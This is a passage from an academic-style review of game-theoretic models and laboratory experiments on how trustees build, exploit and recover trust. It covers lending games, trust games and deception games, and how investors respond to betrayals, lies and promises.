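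Over a long game, a patient trustee betrays about as often as investors can tolerate. Suppose the possible costs are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6, and later rounds count for slightly less than earlier ones. In the equilibria that are best for the trustee, the middle type honours trust in about 47% of rounds and betrays it in another 47%, while investors refuse to trust it in the remaining 5%. With the lending game's critical frequency, the middle type would repay 79% of its loans. These proportions apply to every optimal strategy for that type, so a researcher could check them against one long record.

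However, this result describes only the trustee's best equilibria, and the same game also has equilibria in which nobody trusts. Pei cites studies of online markets in which one recent bad rating hardly affected the sales or prices of a seller with many good ones. This is consistent with trustees using up their reputation gradually, but buyers would react in much the same way if they put the bad rating down to bad luck.

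### When trustees change

Reputations can also recover because the trustee may have been replaced. In *Public trust and government betrayal* (Phelan, 2006), the trustee is a government. An opportunistic government can keep taxes low or confiscate everything households produce, while a trustworthy one can only keep taxes low. Each period there is a small chance that one type replaces the other, and households can't see this happen.

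If a government's type never changed, a sufficiently patient opportunistic government would imitate a trustworthy one forever. Phelan shows that any chance of change, however small, rules this out in equilibria where choices depend only on the current reputation. After a betrayal, the opportunistic government randomizes between confiscating and not for a limited number of periods while trust recovers. Once every household trusts it, it confiscates for certain.

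A government passes up a chance to betray only if doing so earns it more trust. When everybody already trusts it, restraint can't earn any more, so it has no reason to wait. Trust can recover after a betrayal, because households know that a better government may take over. An opportunistic government couldn't always betray in equilibrium, because if it did, a single period of restraint would convince households that it was trustworthy.

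The table applies Phelan's formulas to the running example, with many small investors in each round instead of one. Each investor gains or loses 1, and the trustee's type has a 1% chance of changing in either direction before each round. The trustee's discount factor is 0.9.

| Honoured rounds since last betrayal | Reputation | Share of investors who trust | Chance that a strategic trustee betrays | Chance that a trustee of unknown type betrays |
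|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 56% | 51% | 50% |
| 1 | 3% | 81% | 52% | 50% |
| 2 | 7% | 92% | 54% | 50% |
| 3 | 14% | 97% | 58% | 50% |
| 4 | 29% | 99% | 71% | 50% |
| 5 | 58% | 100% | 100% | 42% |
| 6 or more | 99% | 100% | 100% | 1% |

Leaving aside trustees whose type changes, about 89% of strategic trustees betray again within three rounds, and only about 1.4% go five rounds without doing so. A clean record is therefore strong evidence here that a trustee is not strategic, unlike in the early rounds of the eight-round equilibrium, where both types behave identically. After six honoured rounds, the remaining risk comes from trustees who have just turned strategic, and they betray immediately.

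In Phelan's model, trust doesn't fall before the government betrays it. Phelan acknowledges that it sometimes does with actual governments, and conjectures that it would in the model if households could see how badly the government needed money. Trust would then fall as a fiscal crisis approached, because a crisis makes betrayal more tempting, as a larger stake does in Sobel's model. Phelan's model also has other equilibria, in which players respond to more of the past than the current reputation reflects.

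### When old betrayals disappear from view

A trustee can also regain trust once investors can no longer see the betrayal. In *Limited Records and Reputation*, Liu and Skrzypacz study investors who see only the trustee's last few actions, and find that this limit changes equilibrium behaviour dramatically. Investors may trust someone they know to be strategic, because that trustee has a reason to behave well until the betrayal leaves the visible record.

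Suppose investors see the trustee's last three rounds but don't know how long the trustee has been playing. One trustee in ten is honest, and types never change. The other payoffs are as before. In one equilibrium, a strategic trustee honours trust half the time while a past betrayal is still visible and always betrays once the visible record is clean. Investors who can see the betrayal know the trustee is strategic, but a 50% chance of good treatment is just enough to make them willing to trust. The share who trust rises from 58% right after a betrayal to 84% and then 95% as the trustee honours trust, which makes rebuilding a reputation worthwhile.

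Investors who see three clean rounds can't tell whether a trustee is honest or strategic. Of 100 trustees, 10 are honest and 90 are strategic, and at any time one in fifteen of the strategic trustees, or 6, has a clean visible record. Investors who see a clean record therefore put the chance of honesty at 10 in 16, or 62.5%, and all of them trust. The 6 strategic trustees then betray them. The result is a reputation bubble, in which investors who know the trustee's type help build trust that the trustee later exploits at the expense of investors who don't. If investors saw only two rounds, about 13 strategic trustees would have clean records, and a clean record would no longer be enough for investors to trust.

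### Triggers and traces

A single betrayal after many rounds of honoring trust could fit several of these models. To tell them apart, an observer needs to know the stake in that round, how many more rounds the trustee expected, and how much of the past play investors could see. The table lists the trigger for betrayal in each model and the pattern to look for.

| Model | What triggers betrayal | Pattern in the record |
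|---|---|---|
| Eight-round equilibrium | Too few rounds left to make a reputation worth protecting | Clean early rounds, with first betrayals coming later if the game is longer |
| Sobel | A stake that is large compared with what follows | Good conduct at small stakes, and a first betrayal that moves when the large stake moves |
| Levine and Fudenberg | No particular trigger, since the result concerns only what a patient player earns | No set pattern, and a patient trustee may never betray |
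| Cripps and colleagues | A reputation so strong that one more bad result hardly harms it | More bad results than luck would explain, and the eventual loss of the reputation |
| Pei | Enough reputation in hand to survive a betrayal | Honouring and betrayal mixed near the critical frequency, with small rises and falls in reputation |
| Phelan | Chance while trust is recovering, then full trust | Irregular betrayals, most often soon after earlier ones, and a gradual return of trust after each |
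| Liu and Skrzypacz | The last visible betrayal dropping out of the record | Betrayals just after the visible record becomes clean, a pattern that shows only in the full history |

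## Do people in experiments build trust in order to break it?

Many people do. In lending games with a known last round, borrowers who earn more by defaulting tend to repay early loans and default on late ones, roughly as the eight-round equilibrium predicts. But they keep repaying for longer than it predicts, and some would have repaid even without planning to profit from it later. The experiments differ in how well they distinguish these people from those waiting for a good moment to betray.

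### Borrowers who repay until the end is near

In Camerer and Weigelt's eight-round lending game, strategic borrowers earned 60 for repaying and 150 for defaulting. The experimenters created honest borrowers by paying them 60 for repaying and nothing for defaulting. Players repeated the eight rounds many times, so they could learn.

The table gives the equilibrium for these payoffs under two beliefs that lenders might hold, assuming each time that the belief is correct.

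| Round | Borrowers who get a loan, if a third are honest | Strategic borrowers who default on it | Borrowers who get a loan, if half are honest | Strategic borrowers who default on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 19% | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 56% | 35% | 100% | 0% |
| 6 | 28% | 42% | 100% | 38% |
| 7 | 14% | 56% | 52% | 56% |
| 8 | 7% | 100% | 26% | 100% |

The players' behaviour followed the same general pattern. Camerer, Ho and Chong, who later reanalysed the data, report in *Behavioural Game Theory* that strategic borrowers rarely defaulted in early rounds but usually did in rounds seven and eight if they still got a loan. Lenders lent freely at first and rarely in the last two rounds. Both tendencies grew stronger as the players gained experience.

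However, Camerer and Weigelt found that borrowers repaid more often, and later in the game, than they should have if lenders believed the announced figure of one honest borrower in three, so they added the homemade prior of 17 percentage points. It raises the lenders' belief to about half and moves the first predicted default from round four to round six. Cox, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *Revealed Reputations in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, instead describe the prior as a belief that 17% of the borrowers with an incentive to default would repay anyway. On that reading, the first predicted default moves only to round five.

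Because that number had been chosen to fit the data, Camerer and Weigelt tested it in further sessions in which every borrower earned more by defaulting. Lenders then had no reason to expect honesty except the beliefs they had brought with them. Cox and colleagues report that behaviour in these sessions came surprisingly close to the equilibrium for a belief of 17%. With the payoffs above, that is just over the 14.5% the first lender needs for lending to start.

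Camerer, Ho and Chong tested a rival model, in which far-sighted borrowers repay to teach lenders to lend. They fitted it to about 5,800 choices from the original experiment and used it to predict another 2,900. It got 76% of these right, compared with 72% for a version of the equilibrium that allows for mistakes. The equilibrium version fits the data only with a homemade prior of 91%, which means that nearly all the borrowers with an incentive to default preferred to repay. Camerer, Ho and Chong call this figure absurdly high. The equilibrium version also fails to predict the sharp rise in defaults in rounds seven and eight. People who just liked repaying would have had no reason to stop then, so the rise is good evidence that many borrowers had been repaying to get later loans.

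### Where the equilibrium's predictions fail

The equilibrium predicts that a better reward for repaying makes late lenders less willing to lend. Cox and colleagues recount that when Ochs and Neral changed the payoffs in their version of the game, players responded in the opposite direction. A homemade prior can't fix this, because it changes the round in which borrowers start to default but not the direction in which lending should respond to borrowers' payoffs.

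The theory also predicts behavior poorly in short games, where a reputation has little time to be useful. Brandts and Figueras varied the number of rounds and the probability of an honest player in *An Exploration of Reputation Formation in Experimental Games*. Cox and colleagues note that cooperation in these short games was higher than reputation building would predict. Either some players had other reasons to cooperate or they overestimated the value of a reputation.

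Average behaviour can also resemble the equilibrium even when no individual follows it. If 40% of borrowers always default in round six and the rest never do, the average is the same as if every borrower had defaulted with 40% probability. In *An experimental study of the repeated trust game with incomplete information*, Anderhub, Güth and Engelmann (1999) therefore let players choose probabilities explicitly, so that each person could be compared with the theory. They also had a computer program play the honest trustee, so that this type always rewarded trust.

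Cox and colleagues tested the theory more directly by making it hard for trustees to hide their type. They used a prisoners' dilemma in which one player moves first and the other responds, so the first mover is much like an investor. If both cooperate, each earns 7, and if both defect, each earns 4. If the second mover defects after the first has cooperated, the second mover earns 12 and the first earns nothing. People played five ten-round games with different partners. They then played five more with new partners, who could see how the second movers had behaved in the first five. Nobody knew in advance that these records would be shown.

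Cooperation rose when second movers' histories became visible. Trust increased when the record was good but did not fall when it was bad. In theory, a bad record should reduce trust, because a second mover who has defected against a cooperative partner can't pass for someone who always repays cooperation. Partners should therefore defect from the start, and the second mover has no reputation left to protect.

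This is strong evidence against the theory's account of investors, which predicts that they would stop trusting people with a record of late betrayal. It is weaker evidence that trustees don't plan ahead. In the alternative model that Cox and colleagues propose, players guess how long their partner will keep cooperating and weigh the risk of being betrayed first against the gain from continuing. If they think every round is equally likely to be the one in which their partner defects, they cooperate until the next-to-last round. They still intend to defect, but they don't need to convince anyone that they are honest.

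### Betrayal near the last round

If people learn to reason backwards from the last round, defection should start closer to round one as they gain experience. In an experiment by Selten and Stoecker (1986), summarized by Cox and colleagues, people played 25 ten-round prisoners' dilemmas, and cooperation did end earlier in later games. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel found that players settle on a rule of cooperating up to a certain round, as long as the partner does, and then defecting. Even after players had adopted such rules, cooperation unravelled very slowly from one game to the next.

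Choices alone don't show whether a player decided in advance when to defect. To get closer to players' intentions, Kagel and McGee had teams of two play against each other and recorded the messages between teammates. According to Cox and colleagues, the teams tried to work out when their opponents would defect so that they could defect one round earlier, but didn't consider that their opponents might be thinking the same way. Kagel and McGee found no evidence that teams were trying to pass for an irrational player, such as one committed to tit-for-tat.

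These messages show people planning a betrayal while they are still cooperating. They also suggest that people give the matter less thought than is implied by the usual description of a strategic trustee as someone who pretends to be honest. The teams knew that cooperation was profitable for now and wanted to be the first to defect. Discussing when to defect didn't make them less cooperative. Teams at first cooperated less than individuals did, but they cooperated more as they gained experience and discussed the timing more.

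Bruttel, Güth and Kamecke found that cooperation lasted closer to the final round when players were unsure how many rounds there would be. Many players kept cooperating even after privately learning how many rounds were left, when they could have used that information against their partner. But Normann and Wallace found no significant difference in cooperation between games with a known, random or unclear number of rounds, so the effect may depend on how experimenters create the uncertainty.

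### Calculation, guilt or reciprocity?

When an honest phase is followed by late defection, the same people may be changing their behaviour as the end approaches, or honest people may be doing much of the early cooperating and a few opportunists the defecting. To tell these apart, an experimenter needs to know what each person would do in the last round and in earlier ones.

Reuben and Suetens (2012) used a prisoners' dilemma with an uncertain end and let players give one choice in case the current round was the last and another in case it wasn't. Second movers who repaid cooperation in both cases were acting out of reciprocity, while those who repaid it only if the game would continue were building a reputation. According to Cox and colleagues, between a third and two-thirds of the second movers who cooperated did so for their reputation. When mutual cooperation paid more, the number of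 reputation builders rose relative to the number who always defected, as the theory predicts.

This is the clearest measure of strategic cooperation in these experiments, because a person's two choices differ only in whether more rounds can follow. It could still overstate how much people plan unprompted, because asking about the last round separately may draw attention to a distinction that some players would otherwise have overlooked.

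Experimenters can also detect calculation by changing what a trustee loses by betraying. Brown and Serra-Garcia (2016), in *The Threat of Exclusion and Implicit Contracting*, paired a lender with a borrower for seven rounds. In each round, the lender could lend up to 10 units and named the repayment in advance. The borrower then invested the loan, which tripled it. In one version, a borrower who defaulted could invest again only with a new loan. In the other, the defaulter kept the loan as capital and earned a return on it in every later round.

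Suppose the lender offers 10 units every round, asks for 15 back and stops lending after a default. A borrower who repays six times and defaults in the seventh round gains 120 in either version. Defaulting immediately gains only 30 in the version where the borrower needs new loans, but 150 in the version where the borrower can keep investing the money. A calculating borrower would therefore wait to default in the first version and default at once in the second.

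After one round, 73% of pairs had made and repaid a loan in the version where defaulters needed new loans, compared with 44% in the version where they kept the capital. Cautious lenders account for some of this gap, since pairs in which the lender offered nothing also count as failures. But larger first-round loans were more likely to end in default only in the version where defaulters kept the capital, which suggests that borrowers also responded to the incentive. Guilt doesn't easily explain the difference, because a default costs the lender the same in both versions.

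Roe and Wu (2009) found a similar response in a labour setting. Workers they had classified as selfish imitated cooperative workers when employers could see individual histories, but not when the histories were private.

Guilt does matter to many people, though. Attanasi and colleagues recruited 320 students in Milan, half of them as trustees. Each trustee played a trust game once and then four rounds of it with a different investor. If the investor trusted, the pair's €2 became €4, and the trustee could share it equally or take it all. To measure guilt, the experimenters asked trustees how much they would give back if they had taken the €4, depending on how strongly the investor had expected them to share. Somebody who dislikes disappointing people gives back more when the investor expected more, while a reciprocal person gives back less, because trusting somebody is less generous if you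 expect to profit from it.

By this measure, 76 of the 160 trustees were averse to guilt, 38 were reciprocal, 31 were selfish, and 15 were none of these. Fifty-eight of the 76 guilt-averse trustees felt guilt strongly enough to return at least half the money to an investor who had been certain they would share. If guilt alone explained early honesty, the trustees who felt little or none should have behaved much the same in one round as in four.

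Among the reciprocal, selfish and mildly guilty trustees whose answers stayed private, 16% shared in the single game and 47% shared in the first round of the repeated game, when they had future cooperation to protect. They stopped sharing before the game ended, and none of the pairs that included one of them cooperated through all four rounds.

The experimenters also showed some investors their trustee's answers before the repeated game began. Trustees with little guilt then had less to gain by appearing honest, and the proportion who switched from taking in the single game to sharing in the first repeated round fell from 33% to 16%. This supports the reputation account, unlike the result of Cox and colleagues, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Sharing also cost trustees unusually little in this experiment, because they could show good intentions without giving up any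 money whenever the investor refused to trust them.

Guilt better explains why some people never betray their partner. When investors knew that their trustee felt strong guilt, 13 of 28 pairs cooperated in all four rounds, compared with none of the 30 pairs with a similar trustee when investors didn't know. Guilt seems to keep trustees honest to the end only if investors expect honesty and show that by continuing to trust. Even trustees with strong guilt shared more often in the first of four rounds than in the single game. Their motives are hard to separate because a repeated game can raise both the investor's expectations and the rewards for meeting them.

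### Lies that leave no evidence

In all these games, the investor learns whether the trustee betrayed them. In *The Way People Lie in Markets*, Tergiman and Villeval (2019) studied trustees who could choose how easily an investor could catch them lying. The trustee receives three cards, each equally likely to show a star or be blank, and tells the investor how many stars there are. The investor decides whether to invest 100 tokens, and the computer then reveals one of the three cards at random. The investment becomes 300 tokens if that card shows a star and 30 if it is blank. The trustee earns 230 tokens if the investor invests and 30 otherwise, whatever the card shows.

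Claiming three stars is risky, because any blank card exposes the lie. Claiming two stars is always safe, because it is consistent with either a star or a blank. The table shows how often trustees who lied at least once told each kind of lie when they had the chance. One group of 84 people changed partners every round, and the other group of 78 kept the same partner for all 27 rounds.

| Lie | Chance that the card exposes it | With a new investor each round | With the same investor throughout |
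|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming three stars when there are none | 100% | 27.9% | 1.4% |
| Claiming three stars when there is one | 67% | 30.7% | 2.5% |
| Claiming three stars when there are two | 33% | 41.5% | 16.7% |
| Claiming one or two stars when there are fewer | 0% | 52.1% | 46.7% |

Keeping the same partner nearly eliminated the lies most likely to be discovered, but it did not significantly change how often trustees told lies that could never be discovered. In lasting pairs, 47% of trustees who lied told only deniable lies and were truthful whenever they had three stars, compared with 9% when partners changed. Trustees had good reason to be careful, since investors usually refused to invest right after catching a lie. Yet 97% of trustees in lasting pairs lied at least once, compared with 83% of those with changing partners.

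Few of the liars can have been trying to help the investor. A trustee with no stars knows that any investment will fail, and 64% of the liars in lasting pairs lied at least once when they had no stars.

Deniable lies leave a statistical trace. If trustees always told the truth, a claim of two stars would be followed by a star 67% of the time. At the rates trustees in lasting pairs exaggerated, that would fall to about 52%. An investor who heard this claim 14 times in 27 rounds would see about seven stars instead of nine, which could easily be bad luck. Someone comparing many such trustees would find the pattern much sooner than any one investor.

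These trustees cheated from early in the game where investors couldn't check and protected the rest of their record, rather than building up trust for one large betrayal. By round five, 69% of those in lasting pairs had lied. The approach of a last round doesn't explain the lying, because players knew only that there would be between 20 and 40 rounds. When Tergiman and Villeval had two trustees compete for each investor, 88% told at least one deniable lie whether or not the game had a fixed end.

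### How many people are strategic?

Estimates vary widely because the experiments count different things. Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross (1996) checked whether each individual's choices in a repeated prisoners' dilemma fitted reputation building. According to Cox and colleagues, this was true of only 25% of individuals.

| Study | Behaviour that counts as strategic | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Camerer, Ho and Chong | Repaying in order to teach lenders to lend | 89% of borrowers |
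| Reuben and Suetens | Repaying cooperation except in the last round | 33–67% of second movers who cooperate |
| Tergiman and Villeval | Telling only lies that no card can expose | 47% of trustees who lie to a lasting partner |
| Cooper and colleagues | Choices that fit reputation building | 25% of players |
| Attanasi and colleagues | Taking in a single game but sharing in the first of four rounds, despite little guilt | About 18% of trustees whose answers stayed private |

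The 89% is probably too high for people in general. The model behind it has only two kinds of borrower, those who teach and those who learn passively from past payoffs, so it has no separate category for people who repay out of guilt or reciprocity. The 18% is probably too low, because it leaves out people who feel strong guilt but also plan ahead. The other figures suggest that somewhere between a quarter and a half of people honour trust mainly because it pays, at least in laboratory games with small stakes.

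Experience seems to raise the share of players who anticipate how others learn. *Strategic Teaching and Equilibrium Models of Repeated Trust and Entry Games* drew on 28 sessions of eight-round games and first used one-shot games to measure how many players were honest, instead of inferring it from the repeated games. It found that most players anticipated how others learn, and that more did so as they gained practice. Camerer, Ho and Chong analysed a number-guessing game with a similar model and estimated the share of such players at 24% among newcomers and 77% among people playing their second ten-round game.

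## How do people extend trust, withdraw it and give it back?

If between a quarter and a half of trustees honour trust mainly because it earns them more, investors need a way to decide when to stop trusting. In experiments, they decide mostly by how the trustee has treated them recently. They withdraw trust quickly after a betrayal and often give it back after a few good rounds, which benefits a trustee who can wait for trust to return.

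### What the next investment depends on

In the ten-round investment game, the partner's latest response is the best predictor of how much a player will trust next. King-Casas and colleagues report in *Getting to Know You* that one player's reciprocity strongly predicted the other's later trust. For example, if a trustee repays more just after the investor has cut the transfer, which is more generous than tit-for-tat would require, the investor tends to send more in the next round.

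In the brain scans, a signal in the trustee's dorsal striatum, a region involved in learning from rewards, was stronger when the trustee was about to repay more generously. In early rounds it peaked after the trustee had seen the new investment. As the players got to know each other, the peak moved 14 seconds earlier, to before the investment appeared. Brain responses to rewards shift similarly, from the reward itself to whatever predicts it. By the later rounds, trustees seem to have relied more on the investor's reputation than on the latest transfer. If so, a generous transfer in those rounds may come too late to change a trustee's mind, although a signal that correlates with a choice doesn't prove that the trustee had already made it.

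### What repetition adds, and what a record adds

Bohnet and Huck had a third group besides the fixed partners and the strangers. Investors in this group also met a new trustee each round, but could see how that trustee had behaved before. After ten rounds, all 312 participants then played with strangers without records. An investor earned 50 cents by staying out, and would earn more on average by trusting if trustees honoured that trust more than 40% of the time.

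| Group in rounds 1–10 | Investors who trusted | Trustees who honoured trust | Average return from trusting | Investors who trusted in rounds 11–20 | Trustees who honoured trust in rounds 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers without records | 32% | 30% | 45 cents | 23% | 18% |
| Strangers with records | 43% | 55% | 58 cents | 19% | 18% |
| Fixed partners | 59% | 61% | 61 cents | 32% | 28% |

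When investors could see a trustee's record, trustees honoured trust more often, by 25 percentage points, but investors trusted only 11 points more often. Trustees behaved almost as well towards strangers who could see their history as towards a fixed partner, yet most of those strangers still chose not to trust them, and on average earned less as a result. Bohnet and Huck suggest that the benefits of a record are less obvious to people than the benefits of dealing with the same person again.

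Most of the extra trust disappeared when the rules changed. Former partners still honoured trust somewhat more often than the other groups, and Bohnet and Huck take this as a sign that a close relationship makes people genuinely more trustworthy. But the difference from people who had faced strangers throughout could be due to chance (p = 0.12), and former partners honoured trust only 28% of the time, so trusting them still lost money on average.

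Investors relied mainly on their experience since the change. When the share of trustees who had honoured their trust in the second block was ten percentage points higher, they were about four points more likely to trust again. The same difference in the first block was associated with an increase of about three points among investors who had faced strangers throughout, and less than one point among the others, whose trustees had had a reason to look good. A careful investor should discount a record built under different incentives in this way, but the gap between the groups is small enough to be due to chance. Investors also became about three points less likely to trust with each round. They seem to have expected trustees to honour trust less often towards the end, but that did not happen.

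### How much of the record people need

In *Social Norms, Information and Trust among Strangers*, Duffy, Xie and Lee (2011) varied how much investors could see of trustees' records. Three investors and three trustees played in random pairs, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. An investor could keep 35 points or hand them over. If the investor handed them over, the trustee either kept 100 points and returned nothing, or kept 55 and returned 45. Investors therefore gained on average by trusting only if trustees returned points more than 78% of the time.

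In theory, such a group can sustain complete trust without any records. Everyone cooperates until they meet a cheat, then cheats or refuses to trust from then on, so distrust spreads from one betrayal until it reaches the person who started it. In practice, trustees were trusted and honoured that trust in only about a third of meetings without records. Fixing the number of rounds in advance should have removed the threat of spreading distrust, but it made no significant difference, so fear of that threat probably didn't explain the trust that did occur.

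The table averages the results over sessions. The order matters because each group played under two or three of these rules in turn.

| What investors could see | Investors who trusted | Trustees who honoured trust |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, from the start | 55% | 64% |
| Nothing, after earlier access to records | 48% | 62% |
| The trustee's last move, from the start | 47% | 71% |
| The trustee's last move, after a spell without records | 70% | 85% |
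| The full record, from the start | 82% | 94% |
| The full record, after a spell without records | 85% | 92% |
| The full record, for a fee of 2 points | 74% | 85% |

A full record raised trust whenever it was available, whereas knowledge of the last move raised trust only among people who had first played without it. Duffy and colleagues suggest why a short record should be weaker. A trustee who has cheated can restore their reputation by honouring trust once, and a patient one will think this worth doing. A full record removes that option. Liu and Skrzypacz describe the same weakness, and this is a version of it short enough for the laboratory.

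When the record cost 2 points, only about a quarter of investors bought it. Trustees couldn't tell which investors had bought it, and they honoured trust far more often than they did without records. The investors who bought the record were in effect protecting those who didn't. But this condition always came last, after the group had played with free records, so some of the good behaviour may have carried over.

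### Recovery after bad conduct and after lies

Real trustees respond to the investors they meet, which makes it hard to compare how different investors' trust recovers. *Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) therefore used a scripted trustee. All 262 participants played the investor and believed that their partner was a person. In each round they could keep $6 or pass it to the trustee, in which case it became $18. The trustee returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every round after that. Investors learned what the trustee had chosen even if they had kept their money.

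Before each of the first two rounds, half of the investors also received a note falsely saying that the trustee would return $12. The trustee's earnings imply that the lie worked, with about 67% of these investors passing the money, compared with 47% of the others. Before round three, each investor received an apology, a promise that the trustee would return $9 every time, both, or neither.

Among investors who received no message before round three, roughly 55% passed the money in rounds three to six if the trustee had behaved badly without lying, and 36% if the trustee had lied as well. The curves Schweitzer and colleagues fitted to these choices level off at 89% without a lie and 52% with one. The next table shows how many percentage points a lie or a promise added to or took from the share of investors who trusted.

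| Effect on trust | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Projected long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier lies, with no later message | 0 | −15 | −30 | −36 | −37 |
| A promise, after bad conduct alone | +58 | +35 | +15 | +7 | 0 |
| A promise, after bad conduct and lies | +7 | +12 | +11 | +10 | +8 |

In round three, before the trustee had done anything good, investors who had heard lies were no more distrustful than the others. The difference appeared only as the trustee began to behave well, when each good round restored much more trust among investors who had heard no lies than among those who had. A promise led most of the investors who had heard no lies to trust again at once, but it made little difference in the long run, since four good rounds restored trust nearly as well. The apology had no clear effect on either group, perhaps because it included no explanation or offer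 to return money.

Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust never fully recovers from deception. Four rounds of good behaviour can't establish that, because the 52% figure is a projection. Their design also makes recovery easier than in an ordinary trust game, where a trustee whom nobody trusts has no chance to show improvement.

### Early and late betrayals

An investor betrayed in round one has no earlier cooperation to weigh against the betrayal. In *Getting Off on the Wrong Foot* (2008), Lount, Zhong and colleagues tested whether this matters, using a repeated prisoners' dilemma. A programmed partner either never defected or defected twice in a row at one of three points, and then cooperated for 30 rounds. After 20 of those rounds, the experimenters announced that ten remained. The table gives the share of cooperative choices in those last ten rounds. The first experiment had 138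 students and the second had 108.

| When the partner defected | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1 and 2 | 69% | 61% |
| Rounds 6 and 7 | 77% | 82% |
| Rounds 11 and 12 | 92% | 86% |
| Never | 88% | 83% |

After most breaches, cooperation settled at a steady level within about five rounds, but that level was lower after an immediate breach. Twenty or thirty rounds of perfect behaviour didn't make up for a bad start, though the same betrayal did almost no harm when it followed ten good rounds. The damage seems to have come from the first impression. In the second experiment, people's opinion of the partner right after the breach, rather than their anger, accounted for the breach's effect on later cooperation.

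The participants had all read a text about the benefits of cooperation before they started, which may have made an immediate defection more jarring. An earlier experiment by Bottom and colleagues, which Lount and colleagues discuss, however, found that a breach after about fifteen rounds provoked stronger emotions and reduced cooperation more than one after about five. It didn't test a breach in the first round, so the two results conflict only about how much damage a late betrayal does.

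There is some evidence that people remember a late betrayal too. When Lount and colleagues pooled both experiments, participants who had suffered any breach were less likely to cooperate in the last round, though this result is weak because its p-value of 0.04 comes from a one-sided test. In the first experiment, last-round cooperation was only 62% even among people whose partner had never defected, so much of the earlier cooperation must have depended on the prospect of further rounds.

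### Who is exploitable?

*Monte Carlo Planning Method Estimates Planning Horizons during Interactive Social Exchange* (Hula, Montague and Dayan, 2015) models each player in the ten-round investment game by how much they dislike earning more than their partner, how deeply they reason about that partner, and how many rounds ahead they plan.

The first is a guilt parameter, *g*. A player's satisfaction is

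own earnings − *g* × (amount by which own earnings exceed the partner's).

A trustee who is ahead and returns one unit loses 1 but narrows the gap by 2, which is worth 2*g*. So in a single round, returning money is worthwhile only when *g* is above 1/2. The model has a greedy type with *g* = 0, a guilty type with *g* = 1, and a pragmatic type with *g* = 0.4. The pragmatic type mildly dislikes unfairness, but repaying makes sense for it only if it expects larger transfers later.

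*A model of risk and mental state shifts during social interaction* explains the levels of reasoning in the same game. A level-0 player learns about the partner. A level-1 player knows that the partner is learning too, and a level-2 player knows that the partner knows this. A trustee sees a reason to manage the investor's impression of them only at level 1 or above.

The model's investors keep a score for each of the three types of trustee, starting at 1. After each round, the investor adds to each score the probability that a trustee of that type would have returned what this one did. The investor's belief in a type is that type's share of the total score. Suppose a generous return has probability 0.6 for a guilty trustee, 0.3 for a pragmatic one and 0.1 for a greedy one. After five generous returns the scores are 4, 2.5 and 1.5, so the investor puts the chance that the trustee is guilty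 at 50%. Suppose the trustee then returns nothing, which has probability 0.05, 0.4 and 0.8 for the three types. The investor's belief that the trustee is guilty falls only to 44%. Investors who learn this way won't abandon a partner over one bad round, but they are slow to notice that a partner has changed.

In simulated games, pragmatic level-1 trustees who planned seven rounds ahead began by coaxing (returning more than an even split) and then kept more and more. Guilty level-0 investors believed until almost the end that they were facing a guilty trustee, even if they too planned seven rounds ahead. Guilty level-2 investors with the same horizon cut their transfers soon after the trustee turned greedy. But a level-2 investor who planned only two rounds ahead lost out to a far-sighted trustee for almost the whole game, because understanding the trick didn't help an investor who couldn't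 look far enough ahead to act on it. Greedy level-0 investors were hard to exploit because they sent very little to anyone.

In these simulations, the most successful deceivers were moderately fair-minded and patient. Trustees who planned only two rounds ahead took their profit too early and built much less trust. Greedy trustees took so much that cooperation usually collapsed.

Hula and colleagues also fitted the model to 195 real pairs by finding the settings that made each person's choices most likely. Each round had five possible choices, so a random guess would give each a probability of 20%. The fitted model typically gave the choice a person actually made a probability of about 31%, which is clearly better than chance but leaves a lot unexplained. Investors who had briefly met their trustee seemed to reason less deeply about them than investors with an anonymous trustee did. Hula and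 colleagues suggest that people who have met their partner think less about being deceived.

Foresight may be partly a lasting trait. In *Early childhood investment impacts social decision-making four decades later*, adults who had taken part in an early-childhood programme planned further ahead as investors. But foresight is difficult to measure in a single game. With an impulsive trustee, an investor gains nothing by planning further ahead, so the model often classifies far-sighted investors as short-sighted.

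### Which habits a patient trustee could exploit

A dishonest trustee can profit from investors' readiness to accept a promise, but mostly the first time. A rough calculation using Schweitzer and colleagues' figures shows why. Once trust has settled at 89%, an honest trustee makes about $8 a round, or $40 in five rounds. Suppose another trustee betrays once and then behaves well for four rounds, and investors come back at the rates seen in the experiment.

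| Trustee's conduct over five rounds | Expected earnings |
|---|---|
| Honours trust every time | $40 |
| Betrays once and sends no message | $37 |
| Betrays once, then makes a promise that investors have no reason to doubt | $47 |
| Betrays once, then makes a promise after having lied before | $33 |

The silent betrayal loses money only because investors come back slowly, and Lount and colleagues found that they come back faster when the betrayal follows ten good rounds. A trustee who behaves well at first might therefore profit without promising anything. None of these experiments included a second betrayal after trust had recovered, so it is unknown whether this would work repeatedly. Schweitzer and colleagues suspect that a second betrayal would do far more harm than the first. A trustee who expected that would save the first, less harmful betrayal for the round in which it would earn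 the most.

Treating liars harshly is a better defence, but only against lies people can recognize. It gives trustees a reason to say little or to make only statements that nobody can disprove, as many did in Tergiman and Villeval's card game.

Investors also protect themselves by trusting less as the end approaches. They did so in the final round of both scripted experiments, even with a trustee who had behaved well for many rounds. But they can only do this if they know when the end is coming. If only the trustee knows that the relationship is about to end, or that a better opportunity is about to arise, the trustee can betray them while they are cooperating as usual.

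The most useful habit is to give little weight to good treatment from trustees who needed a good reputation at the time, as Bohnet and Huck's investors seemed to do. A trustee can't overcome this habit with more coaxing, because the investor asks what the trustee stood to gain in each round.

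## What happens when one round matters far more than the rest?

Knowing in advance which round matters most tempts dishonest trustees to wait for it, but it should also make investors more wary. In the laboratory experiment closest to this situation, about a quarter of the dishonest players told the truth until the key round and then lied. More than half of the players who had heard only the truth until then trusted their partner at least as much in the key round as in any earlier one.

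### A game with one expensive lie

*An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2016) used the sender-receiver game, based on Sobel's model of credibility. A sender reports whether a computer has drawn 0 or 1, and a receiver answers with a number from 0 to 1. Each pair played twenty rounds, and round five counted five times as much as any other. By 2019, 417 people, most of them students in Paris, had taken part in 23 sessions.

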